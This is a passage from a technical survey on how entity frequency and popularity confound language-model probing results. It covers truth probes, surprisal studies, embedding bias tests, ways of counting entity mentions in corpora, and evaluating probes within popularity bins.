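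In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) sampled 1,000 entities for each of six properties and asked Llama 2 and other models for the values, such as the population of a town. They then applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions in the models' activations that vary with the target. For Llama-2-13B, the R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

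They did not include a frequency baseline either, only controls with shuffled labels and random vectors. Sampling only from the top tenth of entities by popularity narrowed the range of frequencies and probably weakened the confound. But the regression's target was the number that the model gave, whether or not it was correct. If a model gives higher populations for places that appear more often in its training data, frequency is a cause of that target, and the regression could succeed by detecting frequency.

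Some evidence suggests that models rely on popularity in this way. In Lehmann and colleagues' balanced comparisons, models were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger entity was also the more popular one. The models were choosing between two entities, though, and may behave differently when they have to state a number.

Heinzerling and Inui also edited the activations along the directions they found. Moving the activations for Zittau, a German town, along the "population" direction raised the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the world population at the time. The edits also changed answers about other properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the size of an edit and the model's answer averaged 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others, compared with 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model.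 Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties partly share a general scale from small to large. Frequency could contribute to such a scale, but they did not measure it, so these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Truth and co-occurrence

When a statement joins two names, how often they appear together can predict whether it is true, even if the popularity of each name can't. For example, swapping the countries in the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" produces two false ones. Across the four statements, each name appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the popularity of a single name can't predict truth. But Paris and France appear together far more often than Paris and Peru, so a probe meant to detect truth could score perfectly by detecting which names co-occur. Balancing the popularity of individual entities would not prevent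 this.

The model also learns most such facts from co-occurrence, and Merullo and colleagues found that it tends to encode them more linearly when co-occurrence is more frequent. Holding co-occurrence constant would therefore remove much of the knowledge that a truth probe depends on. A better approach is to find false statements whose terms often co-occur and true statements whose terms rarely do.

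Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with negation. "Paris is not in France" is false, although its two names are as closely associated as before. They measured the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement and correlated it with whether the statement was true:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with text probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 |
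| Cities and countries, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and English meanings | 0.95 |
| Spanish words and English meanings, negated | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark built a "likely" dataset of 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on it learn to detect probable text without seeing any factual statements. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth almost coincide, but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the two conflict. Probes trained on factual statements generalised much better in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

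In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether they contained "not". The two directions were at right angles in the middle layers and lined up only later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may represent "close association" at an intermediate stage, which goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A truth probe that uses only affirmative statements from such a layer could easily be measuring association instead.

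Testing a probe on negated statements doesn't rule out every role for association, even in later layers. In these templates, a statement is true if its terms belong together and it has no "not", or if they don't belong together and it has one. A linear probe can't reproduce this rule by adding a signal for association to a signal for negation. If one linear probe works on both kinds of statement, the model must already have combined the two signals. The result might represent truth in general, or just association with its sign flipped when the statement contains "not".

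Their most convincing evidence against co-occurrence comes from numbers. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contains the same two numbers as its true reverse, so a probe can't learn which is true from how often the numbers appear together. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were still more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

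The interventions are harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of Spanish translations along a probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success), a direction trained on cities and their negations scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B. A direction from the "likely" dataset scored 0.70, although its probe classified truth poorly. They suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations, but leave the question open. They also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

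Later work has the same ambiguity. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that truth probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Under both prompting and fine-tuning, the probe's scores held up better for the believed falsehoods than for the rejected ones for all 15 historical characters.

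Truth is constant in this comparison. Because the comparison uses the change in scores, a fixed difference in frequency between the two groups would cancel out. Changes in likelihood in context would not cancel out, since a claim about the luminiferous aether becomes more likely as text once the speaker is supposed to be Darwin. The result is consistent with a probe that tracks either belief or plausibility.

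Dies and colleagues found that truth judgements also depend on familiarity. They retrained probes after relabelling statements about either fictional or newly invented entities as true, then counted how many real truths the probe stopped classifying as true. Across 21 models, this number was generally higher for the invented entities. The difference was clearest when they instead put such statements in a prompt, after which models often abandoned more than half of the truths they had accepted. Neither Dies and colleagues nor Sturgeon and colleagues counted co-occurrences in training text, so we still don't know how much of a truth probe's score comes from co-occurrence.

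### Surprisal and new metaphors

Frequency has explained away other apparent signals of meaning, including a correlation between language model surprisal and metaphor novelty. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that a model gives a word in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reported that surprisal correlates with how novel people find a metaphor, at 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. The natural interpretation is that novel metaphors are harder to predict from context.

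Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested this against word frequency. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and 15,155 metaphorical words with human ratings. The table uses rarity, the negative log of frequency, so that all the rank correlations are positive.

| Predictor | Correlation with novelty | AUROC for novel metaphors | Correlation with rarity in training text |
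|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity in general English | 0.66 | 0.90 | – |
| Rarity in Pythia's training text | 0.63 | 0.90 | – |
| Surprisal, Pythia-70M after 128 steps | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Surprisal, Pythia-70M fully trained | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal, Pythia-12B fully trained | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Rarity predicted novelty better than surprisal in every setting, even though rarity doesn't depend on the sentence. Surprisal did best after only 128 training steps, when it was nearly identical to rarity. As the models became better at using context, surprisal's correlation with novelty fell.

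Their figures also allow a stricter test, the partial correlation between surprisal and novelty after adjusting both for rarity in the training text. This is about 0.11 for the fully trained Pythia-70M, 0.07 at 128 steps and 0.05 for Pythia-12B. Context may therefore make a small contribution of its own. Rarity may also be part of what makes a metaphor feel new. If so, it confounds the claim about predictability but is also a cause of the novelty ratings.

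### Name frequency and measured bias

The other case involves static embeddings and people's names. The word embedding association test measures bias by checking whether names typical of one group have vectors closer to those of pleasant words than names typical of another group do. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, applied the test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a shared embedding model, updated it on 500,000 tweets from each area, and compared the resulting bias scores with surveys and other measures of racial attitudes.

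| Outcome | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The numbers are standardised regression coefficients. All the coefficients in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The relationships looked robust under the standard controls, which included poverty, education, population density and region, until van Loon and colleagues also controlled for the share of name mentions that were distinctively Black names.

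Their explanation is that positive words are more common than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Names that are rare in an area's tweets therefore end up nearer to unpleasant words, even if nobody says anything unpleasant about people with those names. Black names are rarer in areas where Black people make up a smaller share of the population, and that share is itself related to the outcomes.

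Van Loon and colleagues go too far on segregation in saying that name frequency explains all of the correlations. The segregation coefficient is −0.12 under both sets of controls, so the relationship lost statistical significance but didn't disappear. The evidence is much stronger for implicit bias, where the standard controls changed almost nothing and controlling for name frequency removed about three-quarters of the relationship.

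### When fame does not explain errors

Frequency can also be the wrong explanation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each with one added fact that ruled out one of them, and had the models choose between the two names. Their theory was that models follow associations that are common in training text, so a simple prediction would be that models wrongly choose the more famous scientist.

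In a section called "Raw Fame Does Not Explain the Shortcut", they tested this with a score based on the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions. For all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, errors were less common on those questions than on the rest:

| Model setting | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
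|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

A likely reason is that models know more about famous scientists and can use that knowledge to rule them out. If so, frequency affects the answer through the model's knowledge, and the benefit outweighs the model's preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues instead blame associations between particular scientists and particular awards, institutions or fields. That would make co-occurrence the problem, but they could not count co-occurrences because they had no access to the models' training data.

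This test examined answers rather than probes, but it matters for hallucination detection. Hu and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions to test three detectors that read a model's internal states. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.66. Detectors that rely on popularity would probably struggle on questions like these, but confident errors are hard to detect for other reasons too, and Hu and colleagues did not break down the scores by fame.

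## Measuring entity frequency: corpus counts and Wikipedia statistics

To find out whether a probe relies on frequency, a researcher needs a frequency measure for every entity in the dataset. The most direct measure is the number of times the entity appears in the model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so most studies use a proxy such as Wikipedia page views.

### Counting names in a corpus

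Scanning trillions of tokens for every name would take too long, so researchers search an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a fast one called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "University of Washington" are next to each other in this list, so the software can calculate the count from where the first and last appear in the list. Finding each of these takes about 40 comparisons in a list of 1.4 trillion positions, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of that size.

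Anyone can query infini-gram's indexes of several open corpora online. In an example from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. The tool can also count how often two names appear near each other, by default within 100 tokens. If either name has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of 50,000 documents. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero for two simple words such as "birds" and "oil", so estimates for pairs of famous entities need particular care.

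A newer version, infini-gram mini, covers web pages that the Common Crawl project collected between January and July 2025, as well as two older corpora, according to its *API Endpoint* documentation. It searches by character instead of by token, so a search for "Niger" also counts every "Nigeria", which would overstate Niger's popularity. The original tool avoids most such errors because a match has to begin and end at a token boundary.

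WIMBD, the toolkit from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), uses Elasticsearch, a general search engine. It finds only exact matches, takes a few days to index a large corpus and is expensive to keep running. Gottesman and colleagues describe its searches as case-insensitive, whereas infini-gram's are case-sensitive. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) explains that Elasticsearch can store several versions of the same text, including one that keeps the original formatting, so whether a search ignores case depends on how the researcher sets up the index.

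### Deciding what counts as a mention

Most entities have several names. Chan and colleagues pooled the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.", since a search for only one would miss many mentions. But adding up counts can include the same mention twice. If "Mozart" occurs 1,000 times and 300 of those are part of "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart", adding the two counts gives 1,300. Searching for both names together and counting overlapping matches once gives 1,000.

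Aliases can also bring in mentions of other entities. "City of Light" is a listed alias for Buffalo, New York, but it usually means Paris. Gottesman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 entities in Wikipedia, using a language model to judge whether each passage was about the right one. As they retrieved more passages, the share that were correct fell to 27% when they included aliases and ignored capitalization, but only to 84% when they used just the main name with exact capitalization. The main name alone misses many mentions, but adding unfiltered aliases made the results worse overall.

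Some main names are ambiguous too. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) give the Swiss town of Fully as an example of why they didn't count place names. A search for the town would mostly find the English adverb. Matching capitals helps, except when the adverb starts a sentence. Godey et al. instead counted country names, finding 15 million matches in 3.5 million documents, and assigned each place its country's count. This avoids the problem with Fully but gives Paris the same frequency as the smallest French village.

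People who share a name cause a similar problem. A search for "John Williams" combines mentions of the film composer, the classical guitarist and everyone else with that name. A researcher could count the name only when "guitarist" appears nearby, but would miss most mentions of the guitarist.

#### Entity linking

The more thorough solution is entity linking, in which software uses the surrounding text to match each mention to an entry in a knowledge base. Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For their trivia results, they used the linked entities to count the documents that mention both members of a pair, such as Dante and Florence.

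"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" (Kandpal et al., 2023) counts the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. It reports a check of one such document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The remaining 40% aren't necessarily entity-linking errors, because a document can mention the right Dante and the right Florence without discussing where Dante was born.

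The counts were still accurate enough to predict the effect of removing documents from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents they had linked to a sample of questions, about 30% of the C4 corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, its accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many linked documents.

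Gottesman and colleagues also traced phrases such as "the team" back to the entity they refer to. Their method found more correct passages than the various name searches for 66% to 80% of entities. But annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end GPUs, so annotating the 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's training data at the same speed would take about 17 years.

Linkers miss some entities completely. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero because they suspected linking errors. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2026) also dropped zeros, partly because zero has no logarithm. Their dataset had 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name, but only 4,284 remained in one of their two frequency analyses. Dropping zeros removes many of the rarest names, which are important for detecting a frequency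 confound. Adding one to every count before taking logarithms keeps these names, but it makes a famous entity that the linker missed look unknown.

#### Names, entities and documents

Nishida and colleagues also show why it matters whether researchers count mentions of a name or of an entity. They asked models the same question using different names for its subject. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but gave "actor" as the occupation of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. The researchers then compared accuracy with two counts, which were all mentions of the entity and only those that use the name in the question.

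For questions that used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, the entity count still predicted accuracy after adjusting for the name count, with partial correlations between 0.10 and 0.20. The name count had almost no positive relationship with accuracy after adjusting for the entity count. For questions that used an alternative name, both counts usually helped predict accuracy.

The entity count is therefore the better choice when a probe tests a model's knowledge. The exact-name count is more relevant to whether an unusual string disturbs the activations, because a probe reads the activations for one particular name.

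A researcher also has to choose between counting mentions of an entity and counting documents that mention it. If a biography names its subject 80 times, counting mentions gives it the same weight as 80 news stories that each name the person once, while counting documents gives it the same weight as one of those stories. A model probably learns less from repeated mentions in one text than from the same number of mentions in separate texts, but it surely learns more from a biography than from a passing mention. Neither count is clearly better, so researchers should at least state which one they used.

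### Models with open training text

As of late 2026, researchers can count mentions in the actual training text of several families of models:

| Models | Training text | Ways to count entities |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | The Pile | infini-gram, infini-gram mini, or entity data from Kandpal and colleagues |
| BLOOM | ROOTS | Entity data from Kandpal and colleagues, English only |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124 and later additions | infini-gram |
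| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | Dolma 3 and later additions | An index that the researcher builds |
| SmolLM, LLM360, some NVIDIA models | Released with the models | An index that the researcher builds |
| LMEnt | English Wikipedia | Entity index from Gottesman and colleagues |

Indexing the training text of a recent model takes a lot of computing power and storage. For OLMo 3, Mozafari and colleagues used 16 machines with 380 processor cores each for seven days. The whole project used about 100 terabytes of storage.

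Llama and Qwen models, which are common in probing studies, were released without their training text. Counts from another corpus can be a good substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five corpora, and the rank correlations between the corpora's counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Trivia questions tend to cover topics that people write about, though, so the agreement may be weaker for obscure entities.

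Absolute frequencies are less consistent across corpora. "University of Washington" occurs about 1.7 times per million tokens in RedPajama but 0.7 times per million in DCLM, another collection of web text. When the counts come from a corpus other than the model's training data, ranks or logarithms of rates are therefore safer than raw counts.

### Wikipedia and Wikidata proxies

Page views are the number of times people opened an entity's Wikipedia article during some period. Gottesman and colleagues call them the standard proxy for popularity. But page views measure how often people look an entity up, which can differ from how often they write about it. Many articles cite CNN as a source without prompting readers to look it up, while an actor in a new television series may get millions of views before much has been written about them.

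Wikimedia's current page-view data for Wikipedia start in July 2015 and separate human readers from known bots. Its older "pagecounts" files run from December 2007 to August 2016. They include requests from web crawlers and, for most of that period, leave out the mobile site, so joining the two series creates a jump unrelated to popularity. Papers variously use "page count" to mean page views, these older files or the number of pages that mention an entity.

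The number of Wikipedia pages that mention or link to an entity is closer to what a researcher wants, because it is based on text. Links are easier to count than mentions because each link identifies its entity. Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article, so the number of links to an entity is roughly the number of articles that mention it and whose editors thought a link useful. Mentions in Wikipedia also seem to track mentions elsewhere. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, Wikipedia's document counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with those from the four other corpora.

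Wikipedia page views and mentions can differ considerably. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between an entity's views in 2024 and the number of times its name appeared in 200,000 English articles. Those articles are only about 3% of English Wikipedia, so the counts for rare entities must have been noisy, and the correlation with a full count would probably be higher. The study also counted the facts in a database that have the entity as their object. This count had a rank correlation of 0.31 with mentions and 0.24 with views. It favours entities such as the United States, which is the object of many facts about where people were born.

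Article length measures how much Wikipedia's editors have written about an entity, which depends partly on their enthusiasm. Editors also often move material from the longest articles into separate ones, so length stops rising with fame at some point.

For each entity, Wikidata lists sitelinks, which are links to its pages in Wikipedia's language editions and on other Wikimedia sites. The number of sitelinks measures how widely an entity is covered across languages. It can't exceed the number of sites, so it distinguishes poorly between very famous entities. It can also overstate the popularity of small places, because bots have written millions of short articles about them in a few languages, such as Swedish and Cebuano.

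Some studies combine several of these measures. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate popularity from page views, sitelinks, article length and four counts from a knowledge graph: connected entities, external identifiers, statements and references. They trained the weights on the scores of 34 language models, so that the combined measure would predict how well models answer questions about an entity. This suits their purpose of estimating question difficulty, but using the combined measure as a frequency baseline for a knowledge probe would be circular, since the weights already contain information about what models know.

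These proxies each describe a single entity, so they can't replace a count of how often two entities appear together. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of accuracy on PopQA, including the page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer correlated best with accuracy, including for models trained on much broader data than Wikipedia.

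### Testing page views against corpus counts

Mozafari and colleagues tested page views most directly, using the same entities and the same 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3 training text as for the models' popularity rankings. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and infini-gram to count each entity's name and remaining aliases without counting overlaps twice. For each entity type, the sample again contains only the 200 most-mentioned ("popular") and 200 least-mentioned ("sparse") of 5,000 random Wikidata entities, for a total of 2,000 across all types. They added up each entity's page views from July 2015 to December 2024, the cutoff date of the training text.

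The table gives the rank correlation between page views and mentions:

| Type | All 400 | Popular 200 | Sparse 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.820 | 0.557 | 0.003 |
| Locations | 0.826 | 0.701 | −0.022 |
| Organisations | 0.732 | 0.280 | 0.119 |
| Works of art | 0.713 | 0.160 | 0.137 |
| Products | 0.688 | 0.343 | 0.269 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that mentions and page views correlate strongly overall, but that page views become unreliable for rare entities. The study's design makes both conclusions look stronger than they are.

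The lack of entities of intermediate popularity raises the overall correlation, as it did for the models' own rankings. Suppose page views always ranked the popular entities above the sparse ones but were unrelated to mentions within each group. The rank correlation across all 400 entities would still be 0.75, and the reported average is 0.755. That average therefore shows that page views can usually distinguish a very frequent entity from a very rare one, but it provides almost no evidence that they can rank entities more finely.

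The correlations within each group, by contrast, are likely to be too low. Each group covers only 4% of the original sample, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range because random variation is large compared with the real differences. This probably affects the sparse group most, since its entities may differ by only a handful of mentions. A random sample that includes the middle would probably give a correlation between the overall figure and those within the groups.

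A narrow range can't be the only reason for the poor result among sparse entities, because the larger OLMo model's own popularity rankings had a correlation of 0.308 with mentions in the same group, three times the figure for page views. Errors in the mention counts may also explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4.1 checked aliases but apparently not main names, so every mention of the composer John Williams would also count toward an obscure person with the same name.

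Among popular entities, page views rank locations quite well but works of art very poorly, so they are a much more reliable proxy in a study of famous cities than in one of famous novels.

### Name probabilities and search hits

For a model with private training data, some researchers check a proxy against the model itself. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this for page views with the average log-probability that a model gives to an entity's name. If the name has L tokens, t₁ to t_L, this is

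(1/L) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

This measure is high when the model assigns high probability to each token of the name, given the tokens before it. Across 22 models, its rank correlation with page views averaged 0.70. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation rose steadily with model size, from 0.51 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion.

These results are encouraging for page views, but they don't measure how well page views agree with training counts. A name's log-probability also depends on its spelling, so an unknown band whose name is an everyday phrase can get a high value, while a well-known person with an unusual surname may get a low one.

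Log-probability could serve as a proxy by itself, with the advantage that it is specific to the model. But the model computes it from its own activations, so it may contain some of the information that a probe is meant to detect. A baseline that uses log-probability is therefore not independent of the model, unlike one that uses corpus counts or page views.

Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024), in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, tested the number of results Google reports for an exact search as another proxy. They compared it with counts from BookCorpus, a collection of books in BERT's training data, and with the probability that three models gave an entity in ten generated sentences.

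| Model | Correlation of probability with search hits | Correlation of probability with BookCorpus counts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.873 | 0.57 |
| BART | 0.649 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.45 |

Search hits and BookCorpus counts had a rank correlation of 0.58. At first sight, search hits seem to reflect BERT's training data better than counts from BookCorpus, which was part of that data. This is possible because books are a narrow sample of text and BERT was also trained on Wikipedia.

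Phrase length is a simpler explanation. The dataset's "entities" range from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force". Phrases average 11.6 tokens in the quarter with the fewest hits and 1.2 in the group with the most. Deshmukh and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities, so long phrases almost automatically got low values. Long phrases also get few exact search results, so much of the correlation could come from length and might disappear in a list of ordinary two-word names.

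They also limited the search to pages from before 2018 and before 2024 and found almost the same correlations. Fewer than 2% of entities in the test set moved to a different popularity bin. The choice of date therefore seems to matter little here, but the popularity of celebrities changes more over time than that of phrases like "the film". Search engine totals are also rough estimates that change without notice, so another researcher may not be able to reproduce them.

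### Choosing and reporting a measure

Counting mentions is worth the effort when the model's training text is public. When it is private, counts from a similar public corpus are probably the best substitute, at least for names that aren't too ambiguous. Wikipedia page views are easier to get and avoid the problem of shared names, so reporting them alongside the counts is a useful check.

Popularity counts should stop at the same point as the model's training data. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the training cutoff because later events can make an entity much more popular, and they give Greenland as an example. For a checkpoint from partway through training, Chan and colleagues counted only the mentions up to that point.

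The language of the page views should also match the model's training data. Views of English Wikipedia suit a model trained mostly on English text, but they would badly underestimate the popularity of local politicians for a Polish model, so the Polish study in the section on knowledge probes uses Polish page views. For a multilingual model, a researcher could add up views across languages, ideally weighting each language by its share of the training text.

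Researchers should resolve names to identifiers before looking up statistics. Each Wikidata entry has a permanent identifier, which distinguishes the two John Williamses and leads to the right article in each language. Matching by title is riskier, partly because a renamed article's older views may be recorded under its previous title. Entities without an article need a separate label. Abdallah and colleagues gave them a popularity of zero. This made little difference because these entities were under 1% of the answer options, but it could distort a dataset with many obscure entities.

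Abdallah and colleagues also divided each option's popularity by that of the most popular option in the same question. This works for comparing options within a question, but a frequency baseline needs values that are comparable across the whole dataset. With this scaling, a world capital in one question and a village in another can both score 1.

Studies that use a proxy should report how well it correlates with actual corpus counts for their own entities, wherever an open corpus makes this possible. They should calculate the correlation using ranks or logarithms, ideally with separate figures for common and rare entities, which are more informative than a single one. Adjusting for a poor proxy leaves residual confounding, so a probe can appear to detect more than frequency when it is only detecting frequency more accurately than the proxy measures it.

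## Sorting test examples into popularity bins

If a probe works only by detecting fame, it should fail when the entities it must distinguish are about equally famous. A researcher can check this by sorting the test entities into popularity bins and evaluating the probe separately in each bin. The check needs only the probe's existing scores and a popularity measure that puts the entities in roughly the right order, so there is no need to rerun the model or retrain the probe.

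### The procedure

1. Take the logarithm of each entity's mention count, or of a proxy such as page views.
2. Divide the entities into bins that have either equal numbers of entities or equal widths on the log scale.
3. Fix the edges of the bins before looking at any of the probe's results.
4. Check that each bin contains enough positive and enough negative examples.
5. Calculate the probe's AUROC within each bin, with a confidence interval.
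6. Average the results over the bins.

The logarithm doesn't affect equal-sized bins, because it doesn't change the order of the entities. Equal-width bins need it, since on an ordinary scale nearly every entity would land in the lowest bin. *Entity Linking in 100 Languages* (Shan, Botha and Gillick, 2020) used bins that each covered a factor of ten, plus a separate bin for entities that never appeared in the training data. These bins are easy to interpret and to compare between studies, but their sizes can be very uneven. In one test set, the lowest bin had 3,198 mentions and the highest had 102,203. Equal-sized bins avoid this problem, but the top one may combine entities mentioned a few thousand times with entities mentioned hundreds of millions of times.

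Fixing the bin edges in advance matters because scores in small bins vary a lot by chance, so a researcher who tries several sets of edges will probably find one that makes the probe look good. Using fifths, tenths or powers of ten leaves a researcher few sets of edges to try.

Whether a bin has enough examples depends mostly on the rarer class. If a ranking is no better than chance, the standard error of its AUROC is

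√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 100 of each, a useless probe will score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. With 20 positives and 180 negatives, the range is 0.37 to 0.63, although the bin has just as many entities.

For a probe that does better than chance, researchers usually calculate the interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the bin, with replacement, and recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this with 10,000 samples for a hallucination detector tested on the output of six language models. With 450 responses per model, some of the intervals were 0.13 wide. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained hallucinations, and Rathmayr et al.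 warn that with so few positives even a bootstrap interval may be too narrow.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 entities in five bins of 200, and the share of positives rises from 10% in the least popular bin to 90% in the most popular. A classifier given only each entity's bin can predict the more common label in that bin, or rank the entities by bin.

| Bin | Positives | Negatives | Accuracy of guessing | Balanced accuracy | AUROC of ranking by bin |
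|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least popular) | 20 | 180 | 90% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 140 | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 5 (most popular) | 180 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 0.5 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 74% | 74% | 0.82 |

There are 250,000 ways to pair a positive with a negative. In 188,000 of them the positive is in the more popular bin, so the ranking orders them correctly. In another 34,000 the two entities share a bin, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (188,000 + 17,000) / 250,000, or 0.82. A paper could easily report a score like this as evidence that a model represents the property.

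The same numbers show why the overall AUROC is so sensitive to popularity. In 86% of the pairs, the two entities come from different bins, so popularity can help rank them.

Binning doesn't solve the problem if the researcher reports ordinary accuracy. The guesses are 90% accurate in the two outer bins, which looks excellent even though they use no information about the individual entities. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, corrects this. In the lowest bin, calling everything negative gets all the negatives right and all the positives wrong, so the balanced accuracy is 50%.

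However, balanced accuracy can also make a good probe look useless. Suppose a probe's score reflects both the property and popularity. In the top bin, popularity might raise every score above the probe's threshold, so that it labels all 200 entities positive and gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. The entities that have the property might still score higher than those that don't. AUROC would show this, because it depends only on how scores rank within the bin, which doesn't change when they all rise equally. It is the better choice unless the probe outputs only labels.

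Averaging AUROC over the bins gives a more precise estimate. In this example, a useless probe's average would fall between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases, a much narrower range than for any one bin.

### What overall scores hide

Rathmayr and colleagues provide a real example of a score that rises when groups with different shares of positives are combined. Their probe detects whether a response contains claims that the documents supplied to the model don't support. It uses the activations of a second model, which reads the documents, the question and the response. Across the six models that wrote the responses, the share with unsupported claims ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 on all 2,700 test responses, but averaged 0.857 when they scored each model's responses separately. Some of the overall score therefore comes from recognising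 which kinds of response tend to have unsupported claims.

They also tested whether the probe relied on response length, a plausible shortcut because ranking responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. When they sorted the responses into ten bins by length and compared only responses in the same bin, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881. They conclude that length accounts for little of the probe's performance, which seems right because ten bins remove most of the variation in length.

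The same test works for popularity, with the log of the mention count in place of length. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't run this version, and they acknowledge that they haven't isolated other variables that correlate with unsupported claims.

Binning can also reveal failures that an overall average hides. Shan and colleagues built a system that matches names in text to Wikidata entries, and counted how often each entity appeared in its training data. The system chose the right entity 89% of the time on their main test set.

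| Mentions in training data | Test mentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,198 | 8% |
| 1–9 | 6,564 | 58% |
| 10–99 | 32,371 | 80% |
| 100–999 | 66,232 | 90% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 78,519 | 93% |
| 10,000 or more | 102,203 | 94% |

The two lowest bins contain just over 3% of the test mentions, so failures there barely affect the overall figure. Giving each bin equal weight lowers the average to 70%.

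The choice of average can change which of two systems looks better. An earlier experiment compared a system that stored a separate vector for every entity with one that built the vector from a short description. On held-out Wikipedia text, descriptions put the correct entity among the top 100 candidates only 1.8 percentage points more often. When each bin counted equally, the advantage was 31 points. Descriptions greatly improved results for entities with fewer than ten training mentions and made them slightly worse for those with more than 100.

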